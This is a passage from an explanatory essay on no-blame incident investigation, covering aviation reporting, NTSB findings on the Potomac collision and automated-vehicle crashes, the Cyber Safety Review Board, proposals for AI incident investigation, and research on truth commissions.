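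A pilot who reports a violation is treated better than the offender in Kaplow and Shavell's model, who still pays a reduced penalty after reporting. The enforcement staff never receive her report under her name, so reporting does not make detection more likely, and if they detect the violation anyway, the report removes most of the penalty. Reporting takes her about twenty minutes. The protection does not cover accidents, so a company facing lawsuits over a harm that has already happened could not get the same terms.

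The same incentive is one reason the number of reports cannot measure how often something happens. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude knows a controller may have seen it on radar, so she has a selfish reason to file, while a pilot who found a chart confusing does not. Several people may also report the same event, and NASA does not verify what they write.

Suppose pilots at one airport misread a chart 200 times in a year and report 5% of cases, producing ten reports. After a campaign encouraging them to report, they misread it 150 times and report 12% of cases, producing 18. Reports have nearly doubled, although misreadings have fallen by a quarter. Report counts alone therefore can't show whether a problem is growing, but the database can show that the problem exists and provide a first-hand account of it. A single report would have been enough to warn the TWA crew.

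### Consequences elsewhere

Aviation investigators who assign no blame work alongside officials who do. The FAA can fine airlines and suspend or revoke licences. Appeals go to the NTSB, whose judges are separate from its investigators and received 284 such cases in 2025.

Prosecutors can also bring charges. French investigators published their final report on Air France Flight 447 in 2012, and ten years later Air France and Airbus stood trial in Paris for involuntary manslaughter.

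Compensation is handled through a third process. When someone dies on an international flight, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable for up to 151,880 special drawing rights (about $200,000), whether or not it was careless. Above that limit, the airline can avoid liability by showing that it was not at fault. Insurers normally pay. Because this compensation is partly no-fault, relatives do not have to wait for the investigators.

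The separate tracks help the no-blame process survive politically, because a government that offered grieving families only safety recommendations could not do so for long.

### Recommendations and replies

The NTSB issued 131 safety recommendations in 2025, 39 of them about aviation. As in the EU, recipients don't have to follow them, though the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days. NTSB staff assess the replies, and the Board eventually closes each recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable. By its count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967.

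The 2025 figures are less flattering for aviation, and least flattering for the FAA.

| Closed in 2025 | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transport | 113 | 12 | 90% |
| Aviation | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| Addressed to the FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% |

These are small numbers from a single year. The percentages also exclude open recommendations, and at the end of 2025 the NTSB considered the FAA's response to 60 of those unacceptable. But many fixes never become recommendations. The NTSB counted 320 changes in aviation during 2025 that its work had prompted informally.

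The annual report lists outcomes but not how long they took, so the time to acceptance has to be estimated. The NTSB had 285 open aviation recommendations in September 2024. At the 2025 rate of 25 closures a year, clearing them would take more than eleven years, even if the NTSB issued no new ones. Total closures across all modes of transport in 2025 were well below the five-year average, so the usual wait may be shorter.

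Single cases range from days to decades. When the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopters near Washington in March 2025, the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the Board sent the FAA 25 recommendations. Seventeen years later, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reported that the Board had closed ten of them as unacceptable and that one was still open. (Jennifer Homendy chairs the NTSB, and DCA is the code for Reagan National Airport in Washington.)

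### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter was on a training flight along the Potomac River, its crew using night-vision goggles. American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, was about to land at Reagan National on Runway 33, and the approach to that runway crosses the river.

One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew asked to keep clear of it by sight, and the controller agreed. An alert appeared on the controller's screen 26 seconds before impact. Seven seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, but never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter. The aircraft collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in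 the helicopter.

In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB found that the helicopter was too high and that the controller should have issued a safety alert. These findings could have been used to blame the crew or the controller, but the NTSB kept asking why. Its report covers subjects ranging from altimeters and radio frequencies to the safety culture of the FAA and the Army. In places, the official helicopter route passed only 75 feet below aircraft landing on Runway 33, and it had not been designed to keep helicopters and landing aircraft apart. The helicopter's altimeters may have misled its crew, and busy controllers had come to rely on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

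The Board adopted its findings on 27 January 2026, two days before the twelve-month mark. It placed primary responsibility on the position of the helicopter route and the failure to act on known risks. Homendy said, "Any individual shortcomings were set up for failure by the systems around them."

The FAA already had records of more than 15,200 events since 2021 in which helicopters and airliners near the airport came too close, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026), an account of that final meeting. In 85 of these events, about two a month, the aircraft were dangerously close, less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. These figures come largely from tracking data, so unlike NASA's reports, they measure frequency.

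After a near-collision in the same place in 2013, a local working group also recommended moving the helicopter route away from the airport and marking danger spots on charts, but the FAA did neither.

NTSB staff attributed the inaction partly to how the FAA reviewed the events, which was mostly one at a time to see whether anybody had broken a rule. Often nobody had, because the route itself was the problem, so the FAA never saw the pattern. In the benefits case, an agency that checked each stopped payment against the manual would likewise miss that the payment software was the problem.

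Controllers were also afraid to report, even though they had their own protected reporting programme as well as NASA's. An NTSB specialist told the Board that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. So legal protection is not enough if managers don't want problems reported. The FAA was also slow to cooperate with the investigators and declined some of their requests for data as out of scope.

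The Board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The most contested recommendation concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Most aircraft in busy airspace must transmit ("ADS-B Out") but need not receive ("ADS-B In"). The helicopter was not transmitting, and the jet could not have received its signal anyway. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB* that, according to Homendy, in simulations the jet's crew got a warning 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew got one 48 seconds before. The NTSB had recommended 17 times since 2006 that ADS-B In be required, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

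By 27 July 2026, six months after the report, the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026). Homendy called for all 50 recommendations to be carried out. She did not list the open ones, but several can be identified from later events. In September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, and the FAA had still not said whether it would require ADS-B In. The FAA had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was working on six more. The military's exemption from transmitting was also unresolved.

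Meanwhile, the Senate and House had passed competing bills. The NTSB publicly assessed both, and in February 2026 it told House leaders that their version would not carry out many of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In (NTSB, 2026). The House committees then revised their bill with the NTSB's technical help. On 7 December 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement among the four committees involved. The bill, which Congress has yet to pass, would require ADS-B In, narrow the military exemption and order reviews of helicopter routes nationwide.

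Good findings were not enough here, at least not for two years. The government quickly restricted helicopters around one airport, which the FAA could order by itself at little cost to most aircraft owners. The remaining measures would make many owners buy equipment or make the Army give up a privilege. The findings did give Congress and the bereaved families, who lobbied hard, a detailed list to fight over, and they let the NTSB say publicly when a bill left something out. That is valuable, but it took 67 deaths to prompt anyone to act, after 15,200 earlier events and a warning in 2013 had failed to do so.

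The risk also continued after the report. In August 2026, *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) found that aircraft were still getting too close to one another. In November, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for stronger safety oversight at the airport (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

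### What the model relies on

Serious airline accidents are rare, so investigators can spend a year on one. The Board itself adopted only seven aviation reports in 2025, while staff completed 1,350 smaller ones under delegated authority. An agency that wrongly stopped 15,680 payments could not hold a three-day hearing on each one and would have to investigate the pattern from a sample.

Investigators also need recorded data. Airliners carry flight and voice recorders built to survive crashes, and radar tracks are recorded whether or not anyone cooperates. Without these records, the account of the Potomac collision would have depended on one overloaded controller's memory, because everyone in both aircraft died.

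A pilot's licence is valuable, so a promise not to suspend it gives the pilot a reason to report. Because aircraft need certificates to fly, the FAA can order a change to every plane of a type at once. In the benefits case, nobody licenses the caseworker or the integrator, and no regulator could order every agency with similar payment software to fix it.

Finally, airlines have a commercial interest in one another's safety, since passengers frightened by one crash may avoid flying altogether. This gives competitors a reason to share information about hazards. The FAA and the Army don't have this commercial interest, which may help explain why the system failed around Washington, where they made the decisions that mattered.

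Even where all these conditions hold, the track record cannot show how much of the improvement in safety came from investigations rather than from other changes, such as better engines and weather forecasting. The NTSB itself judges whether a reply counts as accepting a recommendation, and recipients presumably find it easiest to accept what they already planned to do. There is also no similar airline industry without investigators to compare against. The day after the door panel blew out over Oregon, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type, seventeen months before the Board published its report. After the Colgan crash, the change passengers are most likely to have heard of was a law requiring most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flight time. The families campaigned for that law, but the NTSB had not recommended it, and both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. Statistical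 comparisons of how airlines perform after accidents can give better evidence of cause than counting accepted recommendations.

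## No-blame investigation of automated cars and software

The NTSB investigates road crashes as well as aviation accidents, so it applied the aviation method to automated driving, and no new agency was needed. One of its cases, a death in Tempe, Arizona, also went to prosecutors, so the two processes can be compared on the same facts.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

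NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car did. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other.

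The investigators then asked why the last safeguard, the driver, had also failed. Each test car had carried two people until autumn 2017, when Uber cut this to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Their occasional checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year. Nobody seems to have checked Vasquez, who had driven the same route 73 times without a crash. Arizona did not ask companies for a safety plan if they tested with a person in the car.

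Eighteen offenders from a few spot-checks suggest that the problem went well beyond one careless employee, but the NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Its chairman criticised Uber more bluntly, calling the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by the organisation, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. But journalists and prosecutors quote the probable cause rather than the contributing factors, and there the NTSB named the person Elish would have called a moral crumple zone.

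### The same crash in court

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The criminal case went to another county's attorney because the local one had a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019) reports. She returned the case to local prosecutors to decide whether to charge the driver, Vasquez, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020.

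Lawyers for the Uber backup driver asked a judge to return her case to the grand jury. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* describes their 83-page motion, which drew heavily on the NTSB report and argued that the jurors should have heard about Uber's safety practices. The law that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of court covers lawsuits for damages, not criminal cases, so the defence could use a report meant to assign no blame to argue that the blame belonged elsewhere. The judge denied the motion, according to ABC15.

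In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her lawyer told the court that, with only one employee in the car, a crash was a question of "when", not "if". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had one job, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

| | NTSB | Prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What caused the crash, and how can others prevent the next one? | Did anyone commit a crime? |
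| Time taken | 20 months | 12 months for Uber, 64 for the driver |
| Safety driver | Her distraction was the probable cause | Guilty plea, three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Inadequate safety culture contributed | No charge |
| Arizona | Insufficient oversight contributed | Not considered |
| Result for others | Six non-binding recommendations | None |

Neither process settled what Vasquez was looking at. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at her work phone, open on the messaging program Uber's staff used, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The difference matters because watching television broke Uber's rules, while the defence said Uber let drivers use the messaging program on the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the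 two accounts.

Uber may also have had something like the buried memo from the benefits case. Phoenix New Times reported that an Uber operations manager emailed his superiors five days before the crash about frequent minor crashes and managers who ignored safety concerns. After the crash, another employee spoke to a Tempe detective for 48 minutes and, the defence said, offered documents that the detective never requested. The NTSB's report describes Uber's safety culture at length but does not mention a whistleblower or establish which managers had ignored which warnings. The criminal investigation could have pursued that question, but it ended with a case against the driver alone.

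### What changed after Tempe

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car kept to 25 mph or less and again carried two people. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber's software braked even when this could only make a crash less severe, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the engineers. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, newer software recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and braked in time to avoid her.

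These are changes in development practice in the strict sense, because an outsider could inspect them, but Uber made them eleven months before the NTSB adopted its report. The investigators deserve some of the credit, because they had raised their concerns with the company in meetings. But Uber had also commissioned an outside review, the governor of Arizona had suspended its testing there, and the crash had made headlines worldwide. In December 2020 Uber sold the division to Aurora, another developer.

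The city of Tempe made a cheaper fix, replacing decorative brickwork on the median next to the crash site with rocks. The brickwork had looked like a footpath leading to the road.

Only one of the NTSB's six recommendations was directed to Uber, and the other five achieved less. In two of those five, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and then to evaluate the assessments. NHTSA (2020) replied that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way forward. It asked the NTSB to class this reply as acceptable, but the NTSB classed it as unacceptable.

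In two more recommendations, the NTSB asked Arizona to require a safety plan before testing and to have experts review it. When the NTSB published its report, other companies could still test in Arizona the same way Uber had. In the last recommendation, the NTSB asked an association of state vehicle officials to spread the lesson to other states. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for the recommendations to Uber and the association, but none for those to NHTSA and Arizona.

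### Two BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise system steers and controls speed on certain highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia without braking, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) identifies the drivers as the probable cause. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case had no trial date.

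The investigators also found design choices that made these failures easier:

- A camera warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a brief glance at the road restarted the clock. At the San Antonio car's speed, five seconds is about 167 metres.
- The camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it.
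- Above 65 mph, the cruise control deliberately ignored vehicles that its sensors had never seen move, because Ford was worried about sudden braking for bridges and signs.
- Drivers could switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, and could set the speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

Ford was also poorly placed to learn from crashes. Its cars did not notify the company when an airbag went off, so it could be slow to find out about a crash. Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they can only report those they know about, and no federal rule requires cars to record what the automation was doing, so NHTSA's records are probably incomplete.

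The NTSB issued six new recommendations in March 2026. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partially automated cars, including maximum speeds for using the automation. It asked NHTSA to require these cars to notify the manufacturer after a crash, to record data on the automation, and to monitor drivers effectively. It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running.

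According to Shepardson of Reuters, Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", and NHTSA said it would review them and already had three investigations into BlueCruise under way. Neither committed to a change. Shepardson also reported that Homendy said Ford's updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes either.

The NTSB's letters to the recipients, in NTSB (2026), show how counts of closed recommendations can mislead. In 2017 the NTSB had asked the department to define the data that automated cars should record, and NHTSA to make sure that new cars captured it. Nine years later it closed those requests as unacceptable and replaced them. In 2020 it had asked NHTSA to develop a standard for driver monitoring and then make it compulsory. It closed both requests as acceptable, although no such requirement existed, and in the same letter asked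 NHTSA to introduce one. The NTSB can therefore close a request as acceptable because of the recipient's research and effort, even if carmakers are still free to build the same product.

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy called the evidence for partial automation less promising than the evidence for collision warnings and automatic braking. One 2024 study found that partial automation did not lower crash rates, and another found that drivers learn how the warnings work and do other things between warnings.

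### Recommendations and recalls

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can order a recall. It can do so if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, as E&E News' *Feds* explains. The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, whereas a recall reaches cars that people already own.

But a compulsory fix does not always work. Waymo's driverless taxis drove past school buses while children were getting on and off. NHTSA investigated, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, but the cars kept doing it. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. The NTSB then opened an investigation, although nobody had been hurt. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Koopman thinks it will mainly help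 other companies, which would otherwise never learn what went wrong.

A recall makes one company repair one defect, and the company designs the repair. An NTSB recommendation can go to a carmaker, a regulator and a taxi operator at once, but it is not binding, so the NTSB depends on a regulator that is willing to use its powers. Koopman points out that the regulator, NHTSA, often ignores the advice, and lists six recommendations on automation and related technology since 2015 to which NHTSA or its parent department gave unacceptable responses.

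### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has also tried no-blame investigation on software. President Biden ordered the creation of a review board in 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through a SolarWinds product. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, with part-time members from government and technology companies. The board completed three reviews. The first covered a flaw in Log4j, a free component of a huge amount of software, the second covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, and the third, published in April 2024, covered Microsoft.

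In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. They used a Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they had logged in. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it. The company had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after doing so caused an outage, and had no automatic system to take over. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate error made it work on organisations' accounts too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

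Microsoft had started a security programme in November 2023. A month after the board's report, it expanded the programme to include the board's recommendations and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. By September 2024 it was generating, storing and replacing the signing keys for its main cloud services automatically, in dedicated hardware. The change was an unusually close match to one of the board's findings. Microsoft was also under pressure from the federal government, one of its largest customers, and from Congress, which had called its president to testify.

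The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Microsoft cooperated, but a company with less to lose in Washington might not have. The department asked Congress for subpoena powers and a permanent legal basis for the board, but Congress provided neither. Critics also doubted the board's independence because a department official chaired it and some members worked for competitors of the companies under review. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board had never carried out the SolarWinds review that Biden's order had made its first task.

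In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the review board. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The department named no replacements in the months that followed. Unlike the NTSB, the board was based on an executive order, and a memo was enough to dismiss its members.

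### Proposals for AI

The Aspen Policy Academy, a non-partisan training programme, published a framework in 2026 for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to use in investigating AI incidents. The office runs a "regulatory sandbox", which exempts companies from some rules while officials watch them test products. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate incidents together, looking for root causes rather than violations. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

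In Europe, the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis proposes separating the reporting of AI incidents from liability for them. Under the AI Act, companies report serious incidents to authorities that can also take enforcement action against them. American pilots also reported to an authority that could take action against them, until NASA took over their reports.

AI would strain either arrangement in ways that aircraft do not, because a developer can replace a model overnight, while wreckage stays as it was. Uber could rerun the Tempe crash on new software because it had recorded what the car's sensors detected. Investigators trying to explain a model's harmful decision would need the version that made it, along with its inputs and settings. Utah could require companies to keep old versions as a condition of entering the sandbox, since they want the exemptions, but it would have no such leverage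 over anyone else. Protecting reports from liability would not by itself preserve the evidence investigators need.

The developer also usually holds the logs. In the Microsoft case the State Department discovered the intrusion, and it could do so only because it paid extra for detailed logs. A pledge to publish findings is worth little if the company chooses which records the investigators see. (What outside investigators have managed to get from AI companies is a subject of its own.)

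Legal protection would help more here, because it changes the incentive to come forward. In the earlier example, reporting cost a developer 15 million in penalties and 30 million in damages, while silence cost 26 million. If the law kept the report from the victims, who still had a 20% chance of finding out another way, reporting would cost 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 21 million, and the developer would report.

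Keeping investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits would disadvantage victims. Plane crashes are public, so the NTSB's conclusions can be kept out of lawsuits without hiding the harm. But someone whose benefits stopped because of a faulty model may have no other way of learning why. Any such protection would therefore need a separate duty to tell the people affected, which would bring back some of the lawsuits the protection was meant to prevent. I think the duty is worth having despite those lawsuits, although it would make the system less attractive to developers.

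Both proposals have the most trouble addressing harm that is spread thinly across many cases, because somebody has to notice a pattern before anyone can investigate it. Austin detected Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses because the buses carry cameras that record such violations. Reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. In the benefits case, the closest equivalent to the bus cameras is the department's count of successful appeals, but neither a pledge by the developer nor a promise of immunity would give investigators those counts.

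## Studies of truth commissions

The proposals for Utah and Europe assume that somebody has already noticed an incident. A truth commission can start earlier, because its staff collect thousands of accounts and look for the pattern themselves. This seems to suit harm that affects many people slightly. According to Rudling's *Can Colombia be a model for the post truth commission period?*, governments have set up more than 70 commissions, enough for researchers to compare countries with and without one. One team has also tested a village-level version in a randomised experiment.

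### From testimony to report

A commission's mandate fixes the years and the kinds of abuse it may examine. Statement-takers interview people mostly in private. Researchers compare the statements with one another and with whatever archives they can access. A small share of the witnesses speak at public hearings. The work usually takes six months to two years, according to the Auschwitz Institute's *Truth Commissions and Their Contributions to Atrocity Prevention* (2020).

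Argentina's 1984 commission on the people who disappeared under its military dictatorship became a model for later commissions. Its report became a bestseller and contained only four recommendations. Within the year, the government created the human rights office that the commission had suggested. Prosecutors used the commission's evidence against members of the junta.

The wording of a truth commission's mandate determines how much structural fault the commission can examine. South Africa's commission, which began its hearings in 1996 under Archbishop Desmond Tutu, covered killing, abduction, torture and severe ill-treatment between 1960 and 1994. The political theorist Mahmood Mamdani objected that this left out most of apartheid. Officials had forced millions of people from their homes under the law of the time, and those people counted as victims only if they had also suffered one of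 the listed abuses. A mandate limited to unlawful decisions would likewise leave out most of the benefits case, because the caseworkers who stopped 15,680 honest people's payments were mostly following the manual.

### Amnesty for disclosure in South Africa

South Africa's commission could grant amnesty, which was one of the concessions made to negotiate an end to apartheid. Applicants had to apply in person for specific acts, show that the acts had a political objective, and disclose all the relevant facts, but they did not have to apologise. Amnesty protected them from lawsuits as well as prosecution, so their victims could seek reparations only from the state. Anyone who did not apply, or who lied, could still face trial.

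About 7,100 people applied to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission for amnesty, and 849 received it. Many of the rest were prisoners whose crimes had no political objective. Some successful applicants told families who had killed a relative and where the body was, facts that no court had established.

South Africa's offer of amnesty in exchange for disclosure was only as effective as the threat of prosecution. Members of the security police came forward while prosecutors were trying Eugene de Kock, a police death-squad commander who received two life sentences in 1996. Few soldiers applied for amnesty after a court acquitted the former defence minister, Magnus Malan, in the same year. Olsen, Payne and colleagues (2010) note in *When Truth Commissions Improve Human Rights* that few of the people who never came forward were tried, and even fewer were convicted. In 2025 the president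 set up an inquiry into whether officials had blocked those cases.

The commission also held hearings on business, the press, medicine and the courts. These hearings came closest to an inquiry into structural fault, but the commission could offer very little in exchange for testimony because most people in these fields had committed no crime that needed amnesty. The judges declined to appear. The government later rejected a wealth tax on business.

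### Canada's 94 calls to action

Canada's commission could not offer amnesty. It was created by the settlement of a class action by former pupils of the residential schools, in which the federal government and the churches had placed about 150,000 Indigenous children over more than a century. Between 2008 and 2015 it took statements from more than 6,500 people. The settlement did not let it subpoena anyone or, in most cases, name alleged abusers. It had to go to court to get documents from the government's archives.

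Its researchers found records of about 3,200 deaths at the schools. In nearly a third of them, nobody had written down the child's name.

Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission issued 94 calls to action. Journalists and researchers have tracked them since, and their totals differ widely from the government's. The Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research centre in Toronto, counted 13 calls as complete at the end of 2023, eight years after the final report. The federal government has said that more than 85% of the 76 calls that involve it are complete or well under way. Both counts could be right, since the government's figure includes calls that are not yet complete.

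The completed calls include a national day of remembrance, a new citizenship oath, and an inquiry into missing and murdered Indigenous women, which went on to make 231 recommendations of its own. A government can finish that kind of call with one decision. Closing the gaps in health or child welfare takes money and years of work by several governments. (A 2019 law does recognise Indigenous peoples' authority over their own child and family services, but the Auschwitz Institute adds that it must be properly implemented to reduce the number of children in state care.)

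### Countries with and without a commission

*The Justice Balance* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2010) measured how democracy and human rights scores changed in countries that had moved from authoritarian rule to democracy. Countries that used only a truth commission did worse. Countries that combined trials with amnesties had better scores, with or without a truth commission, so this result is little evidence that commissions themselves help. The book's explanation is that trials deter abusers while amnesties keep the old guard from revolting. A commission on its own may alarm perpetrators without punishing them. In Brazil, for example, the armed forces reacted aggressively to the decision to hold one.

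The political scientist Wiebelhaus-Brahm used a wider sample, all countries with available data, and also found worse human rights scores after commissions and no effect on democracy. But his case studies of Chile, El Salvador, South Africa and Uganda suggested benefits that the scores did not capture.

The main difficulty with these comparisons is selection, because the conditions that lead a country to hold a commission also affect how well it does afterwards. Suppose that 80 countries emerge from dictatorship. In 40 of them the old regime collapses, and respect for human rights improves by 4 points on some scale. In the other 40 the generals negotiate their exit and keep some power, and the improvement is 1 point. Suppose also that commissions have no effect, but are easier to set up where the old regime has collapsed, so 30 countries in the first group and 10 in the second hold one. Countries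 with a commission then improve by 3.25 points on average and the others by 1.75, but the 1.5-point difference comes entirely from how the dictatorships ended.

Selection can also make commissions look harmful. If governments set up commissions mainly where abuses were worst, and those places stay violent for longer, countries with commissions will score worse.

The Auschwitz Institute tried to choose a fairer comparison group for 50 commissions, using 54 countries that had come out of internal violence without one. Only one of 12 indicators of democracy differed significantly between the groups. When the researchers kept only the 34 commissions they considered legitimate, ten did. On the main scale, from −10 to +10, countries with these commissions improved by 5.2 points more than countries without one.

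To count as legitimate, a commission had to start after the violence had fully ended, have a complete and even-handed mandate, and publish its report. A country where the killing has stopped and the government allows a critical report is probably already on a better path, so these criteria may have selected for countries with better prospects as much as for better commissions. The institute's estimate of a 46% greater reduction in the risk of mass atrocity also appears to come from the part of its model that compares countries' average levels of risk, so some of the gap may have existed before the commissions. The institute warns that it cannot attribute the reduction to the commissions.

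*Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) dealt with selection more carefully. It followed 111 transitions in 89 countries, compared each country with its own past, and matched countries on factors such as earlier repression and how the old regime had ended. Prosecutions were associated with less torture and killing, and amnesties with more civil and political rights, but countries with both showed no additional improvement. Olsen, Payne and Reiter, who had proposed the combination nine years earlier, co-wrote the paper. The effects were also small. Ten prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with a decline of about 1.4 points for the outbreak of civil war. The study did not test truth commissions, so the claim that they help alongside trials and amnesties still rests on the older method.

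Bakiner's *Truth Commission Impact* (2011) examined ten ways a commission might have an effect and found strong support for two: governments sometimes carry out recommendations soon after the report, and campaigners sometimes use the report to force change much later.

### What became of the recommendations

*A Cross-National Analysis of Implementation* (Skaar, Wiebelhaus-Brahm and García-Godos, 2022) examined nearly 1,000 recommendations by 13 truth commissions in Latin America and found that governments had acted on most of them, at least in part. For years, the usual view had been that governments ignored most of what commissions recommended. The study divided the recommendations into 1,512 separate actions, since one recommendation often includes several. About three quarters of the recommendations aimed to change institutions and laws, and the others responded to the harm that victims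 had suffered.

*Examining Compliance with Domestic Human Rights Bodies* analyses 11 of these commissions and finds that governments complied less when a commission made many recommendations. They were more likely to carry out legal reforms and less likely to carry out measures that addressed the past. The strength of civil society made no significant difference, which does not fit well with Bakiner's second route. *Explaining the Timeliness of Implementation of Truth Commission Recommendations*, which covers nearly 700 recommendations, shows that governments implemented them faster when the commission came immediately after a transition. Commissions that came five or more years after a transition asked for more reparations, and governments granted them less regularly, according to *Temporal Patterns in Latin American Truth Commission Recommendation Formulation and Implementation*.

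Argentina's four recommendations and Canada's 94 fit this pattern, though two countries prove nothing.

These are much better figures than anyone had before, but a government that carries out a recommendation may have planned the reform anyway, so it is easy to give a commission too much credit. For example, one of the Auschwitz Institute's country experts credited Canada's commission with the rule that judges must consider alternatives to prison with particular attention to Aboriginal offenders. Parliament had put that rule into the Criminal Code in 1996, twelve years before the commission began.

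### A randomised experiment in Sierra Leone

Random assignment removes the selection problem, and researchers had a chance to use it in villages in Sierra Leone. The civil war of 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 people, and much of the violence was between neighbours. The national truth commission collected more than 7,000 statements but reached few people in the countryside. In 2007 a Sierra Leonean charity called Fambul Tok ("family talk") began organising reconciliation locally.

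The charity first got the consent of the chiefs in a group of up to ten villages. Over several months, a committee of local leaders, survivors and former fighters learned mediation and approached victims and perpetrators. At a two-day bonfire ceremony, victims described what had happened to them, and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. Nobody faced punishment or received money. Each ceremony cost $150 to $200. Afterwards the charity helped set up a women's group, a "peace tree" where people could settle disputes and, in some places, a communal farm.

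Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016) reported results for 2,383 people in 200 villages in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*. According to their working paper, *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (2015), they matched 100 willing groups of villages in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for the programme. Interviewers with no connection to the charity returned to the first 40 groups after 9 and 31 months, and to the other 60 after about 18 months. The Ebola epidemic cut short a third round.

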